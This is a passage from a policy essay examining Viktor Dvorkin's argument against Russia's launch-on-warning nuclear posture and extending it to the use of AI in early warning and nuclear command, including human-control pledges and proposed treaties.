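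Ryabikhin lists other causes of malfunction, including mistakes by personnel, natural phenomena the programmers had not allowed for, and ignorance of how other countries' missiles behave. He also considers the warning system "quite open to cyber-attack," although he thinks Russia can protect its command system by keeping it off the internet. Cartwright and Dvorkin believed computers had made errors much rarer but that cyberattacks were making false alerts more likely again.

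Even a very small risk builds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a fatal error is 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A yearly chance of 0.01 per cent would give about 0.5 per cent over the same period, and a yearly chance of 1 per cent would give about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, which would also vary from year to year. Dvorkin expects it to be highest during a crisis.

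His reason is that leaders who would act sensibly in calm conditions may not do so amid what he calls "militaristic frenzy." In 2019 he added that individual leaders were gaining power at the expense of institutions, even in democracies, which leaves fewer people able to stop a bad decision.

A false alarm is also easier to believe in a crisis. Suppose a false warning of a massive attack appears on one day in 10,000, and a real attack always produces a warning. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, a warning is about 99 per cent likely to be false. If leaders in a crisis think the chance is one in 1,000, the same warning will look about 91 per cent likely to be true. If they had overestimated the danger beforehand, they could reason correctly from the evidence and still start a nuclear war by mistake.

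The third premise is about which weapons Russia has. Dvorkin concedes that launching ICBMs on warning might have been reasonable in Soviet times, when most of them stood in vulnerable fixed launchers. (Podvig doubts that this was Soviet policy. He titled a 2019 post "Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture? The Soviet Union didn't.") Dvorkin thinks most of Russia's mobile ICBMs would now survive an American first strike.

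### What the two governments have declared

Russia keeps the option of launch on warning in its published policy on nuclear deterrence, the *Basic Principles*. As Arbatov explains, the 2020 edition allows for a nuclear response to "reliable information on a launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. The November 2024 edition kept this provision and added a similar one for a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles that cross Russia's border.

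Arbatov asks how Russia could get reliable information about such an attack, since its early-warning system cannot detect most of these weapons. He also asks what would count as "massive", given that Ukraine sometimes sends more than a hundred drones at a time. A decision based on such warning could be even more error-prone than the launch on warning Dvorkin objects to, although the document permits a nuclear response without requiring one.

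In June 2024, President Putin said that Russia did not yet need a preemptive strike because it could be sure of destroying the enemy in a "counter-retaliatory strike," the Russian term for launch on warning. This is a reason to keep the option, since a leader who trusts it may feel less pressure to strike first. But if Dvorkin is right about survivability, an ordinary retaliatory strike should give the same reassurance.

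In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said that the United States also kept the option to launch while under attack, but that it had designed its forces to withstand a first strike and did not rely on launching early. Dvorkin had noted in 2015 that Moscow had never made a comparable statement, although its investment in mobile missiles and submarines implied a similar approach.

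### The case for keeping the option

Ivan Kalugin and Dmitry Stefanovich pose the most serious challenge to Dvorkin, with a model of a nuclear exchange made for the Russian International Affairs Council. In their simulation, a surprise American strike destroys up to 86 per cent of Russia's delivery systems. Only 13 or 14 of 138 silo-based missiles survive, along with about 30 of 176 submarine missiles and about 30 of 180 mobile ICBMs. This contradicts Dvorkin's claim that most mobile ICBMs would survive.

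Dvorkin's claim depends heavily on how much notice Russia has of an attack. In peacetime, some launchers are in garrison and some submarines are in port, at locations an attacker knows. Kalugin and Stefanovich recommend keeping more of both on patrol, at least in a period of threat. If a crisis came before the attack, Russia would probably have dispersed them, and Dvorkin's claim would be more plausible. But a nuclear attack would need fewer weapons and less visible preparation than a conventional one, so Russia might get little notice.

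Kalugin and Stefanovich expect about 250 Russian warheads to survive, half of the 500 that Dvorkin and Pyriev projected. If stopping each warhead again takes four interceptors, the 352 interceptors that Krivolapov projects would let 162 of the 250 through. A thousand interceptors would stop them all. Launching on warning would let Russia get many more warheads into the air, so it would become more valuable to Russia if the United States built defences on that scale.

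The two sides also disagree about what stability requires. Kalugin and Stefanovich compare the forces each country would have left. Waiting to retaliate leaves the attacker with a larger advantage than launching under attack does, so they conclude that lowering missile readiness would harm stability. Dvorkin asks only whether the surviving forces could inflict unacceptable damage. By that standard their model's results support him, because the surviving Russian forces could still strike every major American city. The attack would be worthwhile only if the attacker valued an advantage in leftover missiles more than its own cities.

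Blair, Esin and colleagues (2011) also support Dvorkin's position in *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*. They simulated nuclear exchanges between smaller American and Russian arsenals that were off alert, with limited missile defences, and found that deterrence could remain stable. Both models depend on assumptions about how many launchers are hidden or at sea.

Some defenders of launch on warning emphasise the attacker's doubt more. If American planners think that Russia might launch on warning, they cannot count on destroying its missiles in their silos. Dvorkin can reply that deterrence is already strong enough without this doubt. Some doubt would also remain if Russia renounced launch on warning, because an attacker could never be certain that Russia would keep its word.

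Russia would lose most of its silo-based missiles if it did not launch them on warning of an attack. Dvorkin accepts this loss because other weapons could survive to retaliate, but this only partly solves the problem. Russia has continued to develop the Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile that carries many warheads, and the more warheads it places in silos, the more it stands to lose by waiting.

Dvorkin's argument does not address an attack on Russia's leaders or communications, which could leave nobody able to order the launch of surviving missiles. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes such a decapitating strike as one of Moscow's main concerns. The hardened command centres he cites would help only if the leaders reached them and the links to the missiles still worked. Russia has a backup command system, Perimeter, in case those conditions are not met.

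Launch on warning does little to solve this problem either. A missile fired from close by might arrive before leaders had checked the warning and decided whether to launch. The Pershing II would have left them almost no time. Protected command posts and backup communications would help against such an attack without requiring leaders to decide within minutes.

PIR Center (2021) published a more direct objection, that a country can be sure of a second strike because it launches its missiles once it receives certified warning of a massive attack. This assumes that too few of its forces would survive for it to wait, which Dvorkin denies. If the 86 per cent estimate is right, the objection has some force where the adversary is willing to accept heavy losses, but little where it fears losing its major cities.

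### Giving up launch on warning

Dvorkin wants the US and Russian presidents to renounce launch on warning together. Their armed forces would also stop practising missile launches based on data from early-warning systems. Once relations had recovered, the two countries would lower the readiness of their missiles in stages and demonstrate these steps to each other, with verification under New START. Lower readiness would give leaders more time to decide whether to launch.

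Neither government could check the other's promise, since each would keep the same missiles, sensors and communications. Either could bring back the old plans at any time. Dvorkin admits that the first steps are unverifiable, but compares them to the 1994 pledges by Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin not to aim missiles at each other's countries. Those pledges were also unverifiable, and he says that both countries trust them.

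That comparison shows that an unverified pledge is politically possible, but not that it would achieve much. The two countries gave up very little with the 1994 pledges because crews could restore the old targets within minutes. An unverified renunciation of launch on warning would be just as easy to reverse unless the armed forces also changed their plans and training. The ban on exercises matters because officers who no longer rehearse a launch within minutes would find it harder to carry one out. However, an outside observer often could not tell whether a missile exercise had simulated launch on warning or retaliation.

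Another problem with the objection is that each country could reduce the danger from its own false alarms by acting alone. If Russia sincerely stopped planning to launch on warning, a false alarm there would be less likely to cause a war, whether or not Washington could verify the change. The same applies to the United States. A joint decision would still be easier to defend politically within each country.

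Verification matters much more for the later steps, because a country that had lowered the readiness of its missiles would want to know that its rival had done so too. In a crisis, each might rush to return its forces to readiness, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. Keeping some submarines and mobile missiles out of the rival's reach throughout would reduce that temptation. The treaty that Dvorkin meant to use for verification has expired, so the two countries would have to negotiate new inspections before taking these steps.

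Russia would still need its satellites and radars. Dvorkin would use them mainly to monitor missile launches around the world, including accidental and provocative ones, and to check whether countries were keeping to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that restricts exports of missile technology. Ryabikhin also wants Russia and the United States to share warning data. In the 1990s the two countries nearly opened a joint centre in Moscow for this purpose. With such a centre, a Russian officer who saw a suspicious launch could ask an American colleague about it before the president had to decide how to respond.

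## What his argument implies for automation and AI in nuclear command

Dvorkin objects to launch on warning because computers can be wrong and leaders have only minutes to find out. The same worries apply to using AI in nuclear command, but Dvorkin does not appear to have published anything on that subject in Russian or English. Strelets credits him with more than 500 works and lists only a small selection. None of the listed titles concerns AI, though he may have mentioned it elsewhere.

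Dvorkin has written about computer errors as part of his case against launch on warning. In 2015 he cited with approval the Pentagon's view that a retaliatory strike leaves time to find mistakes in the analysis of warning data. In 2019 he wrote that information systems were becoming more vulnerable and gave this as a reason to base more of Russia's planning on the retaliatory strike.

Dvorkin mentions AI in an annex to *U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue Track-2 Format Key Findings, 2020-2021*, by Ivanov, Stepanova and colleagues (2022), a report on talks between retired Russian and American officers. He lists it with hypersonic weapons and constant surveillance from space among the technologies that some experts think could undermine nuclear retaliation. He expects deterrence to hold because nuclear forces will keep improving in concealment, protection and speed of response. This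 judgment is about whether the weapons will survive and doesn't address who or what should command them.

The annex also discusses "autonomous nuclear weapon systems", as does Dvorkin's 2021 article. By this he means the uncrewed weapons Poseidon and Burevestnik, not computers with authority to fire. Applying his reasoning to AI in command is therefore an inference.

### What Russia automates

Nuclear command involves detecting an attack, advising leaders, deciding whether to launch and transmitting orders. Computers do much more of the detection than the decision-making, so a promise of "human control" means little unless it is clear which of these tasks it covers.

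Machines do most of the detection, from registering a launch to calculating where the warheads are going. In 2015 Dvorkin expected Russia's new satellite system to take over some of the calculations. People judge whether the alarm is real. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey by Oleg Shakirov, draws largely on Russian military journals. It describes a case in which radars and command posts detected a launch and personnel analysed the missile's parameters to decide whether the detection was valid. Yuri Anoshko, who headed a company that makes warning radars, wants people to keep making these decisions because a software error could have irreversible consequences.

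Much less is public about the systems that advise leaders. In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich writes that elements of AI already support decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. His detailed examples are mundane. They include a 2015 model for supplying mobile missile units and a neural network, made public in 2018, that predicts how long missile components will last, which its developers tried out on air conditioners. He expects later systems to estimate the scale, source and possible purpose of an attack, help move launchers out of danger and plan the retaliation.

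The Strategic Missile Forces' own encyclopaedia defines AI broadly enough to include expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from a stored body of knowledge. A Russian officer who says the forces use AI may therefore mean something much older than a modern neural network.

Sergei Karakayev, as commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, has called the transmission of launch orders automated but not automatic. He says the equipment carries the order but people must act on it, and better AI will not replace the crews on duty. The military scholar Igor Fazletdinov likewise argues that AI, however advanced, should not remove people from the control of nuclear weapons. Shakirov records both views, which are good evidence of what the Russian military says it wants, but outsiders cannot inspect the equipment.

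The political and military leadership decides whether to launch, except possibly in the case of a system designed for a war in which those leaders are dead. Ryabikhin describes a control centre for the nuclear forces that manages the use of the weapons once the leaders have decided.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union brought Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, into service in the mid-1980s. It is a backup in case a first strike kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces. Its main component is a command missile with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. As the missile flies across the country, it broadcasts launch orders to the surviving weapons.

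The best-known account comes largely from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system. He said that a small crew in a protected bunker could launch the command missiles only after the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communications with the General Staff had failed. He also said that the Soviet authorities considered and rejected a version without a crew.

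Other accounts differ. Ivanov and colleagues report that the Russian side in their talks described Perimeter as "automatic". Fox News also calls it automatic, but quotes Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military technology, who sees its survival as a sign that Russia prefers semiautomatic systems. Stefanovich says that a human always remains in the chain. He adds that fully automatic retaliation is technically feasible, and that giving machines this authority in advance could be considered again if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly.

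Part of the disagreement may be about what "automatic" means. If a crew must release the command missiles and the equipment then distributes the orders without further human action, one person could reasonably call the system automatic and another could say that a human decides. Nobody outside the Russian military can confirm how the present version works.

Perimeter, if operated by a crew, fits fairly well with Dvorkin's preference for waiting. A leader who is confident that Russia will retaliate even after his death has less reason to launch on a warning. According to Yarynich, a false missile warning could not trigger the system by itself, because there would be no explosions to detect. Without a crew, however, faulty sensors and broken communications could together launch much of the arsenal, with nobody there to question the sensor readings. The Russian participants in the talks said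 that Perimeter was not exposed to cyberattack, but even if that is true, the system could still fail because of a design mistake.

### Whether AI would make warnings safer

Warning sensors can produce more data than people can examine in a few minutes, which is the main attraction of using AI. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation if governments understand the risks better. Stefanovich also expects AI to improve the analysis of data from warning satellites and radars. A program that recognised sunlight on clouds, the cause of the 1983 false alarm, might dismiss it in seconds and free officers to examine other data.

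Software cannot shorten the time a missile takes to rise into the radars' view. AI can speed up only the processing and briefing, unless it leads decision-makers to act on satellite data alone. By Arbatov's figures, that would give them another 8 to 13 minutes, but they would lose the radars' independent check.

More accurate warnings could also make leaders readier to launch. In the earlier example, with a false warning on one day in 10,000, leaders in a crisis would think a warning about 91 per cent likely to be true. If AI cut false warnings to one day in 100,000, the figure would rise to 99 per cent, so each remaining false alarm would be harder to disbelieve. The daily risk of a mistaken launch is

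*f* × *q*

where *f* is the chance of a false alarm and *q* is the chance that leaders respond to it by launching. If AI reduces *f* tenfold but the added confidence raises *q* from 5 to 50 per cent, the risk stays exactly the same.

Experience could not quickly show whether *f* had fallen. A system would have to run for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 10,000. For one day in 100,000, it would take about 820 years. Engineers can test software much faster on simulated attacks, but they can simulate only the situations they think of. The designers of the Soviet satellite system, for example, had not foreseen the conditions that caused its false alarm in 1983.

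AI could also add a new kind of error when it merges data from several sources, which Stefanovich lists among the benefits of modern systems. Suppose the satellites and the radars each give a false sign of attack on one day in 1,000, independently of each other. Both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. If the software that merges their data falsely reports an attack on one day in 10,000, it will produce a hundred times as many false alarms as the satellites and radars would by both being wrong on the same day. Officers can guard against this by keeping access to the separate readings, but they need time to look at them.

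Stefanovich is most worried about officers who are formally in charge but base their views only on the machine's conclusions. In 2025 he cited Lavender, a program Israel used to designate targets in Gaza, as an example of people approving what an AI-assisted system suggests. A nuclear officer would have even less chance to check a recommendation, because the evidence would be a few minutes old and the missiles still in flight.

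Much therefore depends on how commanders use any time they save. If AI finishes its analysis two minutes sooner and officers must spend those minutes on the raw data, a mistaken launch becomes less likely. The check is no better than before if planners use the time to launch the missiles earlier. Faster processing might also make launch on warning possible against a missile fired from a nearby submarine, for which there is barely time today. Russia would then have the option when its leaders have the least time to think.

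### Removing the deadline

Dvorkin's remedy is to stop planning to launch on warning, so it does not require good warning software. If leaders intend to wait until warheads have landed, most false alarms will end when nothing explodes. In the meantime, Russia might still disperse its mobile launchers in response to an imaginary attack, and the United States might mistake this for preparation to strike. But leaders would have time to correct the mistake before they used nuclear weapons.

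The remedy assumes that enough Russian missiles would survive, but American AI could make mobile launchers easier to find by improving the analysis of satellite images. Stefanovich regards targeting as the most promising use of machine learning in nuclear operations, because automated image processing can identify targets quickly and locate them precisely. According to the European Leadership Network, Russian authors also worry that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. In his one known remark about AI, Dvorkin responds to this sort of fear, but he gives no figures to show that concealment will keep up with surveillance. If concealment fell behind, Russia would have a stronger motive to fire before its missiles were hit.

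A slower decision can also rest on false information. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) lists three ways an adversary might exploit AI: by interfering with nuclear command systems, by exposing decision-makers to disinformation, and by making nuclear forces less lethal or less able to survive. After a real explosion, leaders would have to establish who was responsible, how large the attack was and which of their forces remained, perhaps with many of their sensors and communications gone. A forged order or a fabricated recording could lead them to retaliate against the wrong country.

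Waiting seems better than a deadline of minutes, even though it also gives a deceiver more time, because officials can look for evidence from sources the deceiver does not control and telephone the government they suspect. They would need to arrange those sources and telephone lines beforehand.

### Human control in Russian policy

Russia's *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, submitted to the UN in 2025, sets out the country's official position on military AI but does not mention nuclear weapons. Russia holds that humans always remain responsible for decisions to use force, but that each state should choose its own forms of control, which need not include direct human control. Either a human operator or "a higher-level control system" must be able to intervene, which, read literally, would allow one machine to supervise another.

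Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which it says has no basis in law, and sees no convincing reason for new restrictions on weapons that use AI. It also argues that AI can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by moral and religious convictions. In nuclear command, human reluctance can be a safeguard, as it was when Petrov refused to believe the warning on his screens.

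Russia's submission recommends giving priority to AI that collects and processes information for military decisions, and presents this as a way to reduce risk, but Stefanovich fears that this use of AI could replace officers' own judgment. Both could be right, if the software leaves officers enough time and evidence to disagree with it. Stefanovich proposes some transparency about how militaries use decision-support systems, including those in early warning. This would be a modest step, but other governments could at least learn whether a person has to examine the data before it reaches the president.

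Nataliya Stepanova, a researcher at Moscow's Institute for US and Canadian Studies, is more restrictive. In her overview of the Russian-American talks, she advises against using AI to manage critical infrastructure, especially nuclear command, because AI is unpredictable. She alone is responsible for the overview, so her advice cannot be attributed to Dvorkin, although he took part in the talks.

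### Pledges and proposals

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to that statement. Stefanovich thinks American efforts to promote human control are rather cynical, given Washington's own interest in AI for nuclear command. He points to a contract with Anduril, whose software will exchange and process data from military satellites, including those used for early warning. But a government can use AI to process satellite data and still reserve the launch decision for a person.

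Dvorkin's reasoning suggests a different criticism of the pledge. A president who approved a launch within five minutes, based on a computer's assessment, would still be keeping the pledge. Launch on warning has always involved a human decision, and Dvorkin wants to eliminate that hurried decision.

Proposals from outside governments go further. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) combines voluntary national measures with a political declaration and a prohibition on offensive AI capabilities. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) warns that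 efforts to govern these risks are struggling to keep pace with the technology.

Negotiators would have to decide what counts as reckless. A ban on machines that launch missiles by themselves would be the easiest to agree on, since Russian officers already say they oppose such machines, but it would not cover AI used for warning or advice. A rule closer to Dvorkin's concerns would forbid any use of AI that shortens the time people have to check an attack warning. Other countries could hardly verify compliance with either rule by inspecting software, because its owner could change it the next day.

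Some proposals deal with corrupted information instead. Natalia Romashkina, a colleague of Dvorkin's at IMEMO, wants Russia and the United States to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's strategic command systems. Shakirov suggests that governments discuss a similar rule for AI used in nuclear forces. The rule would build on the old arms control commitment not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that each side uses to monitor the other. Stepanova notes that it is difficult to establish who carried out a cyberattack, so violations would be hard to prove. She also proposes a virtual version of the joint warning centre that the two countries planned in Moscow but never opened.
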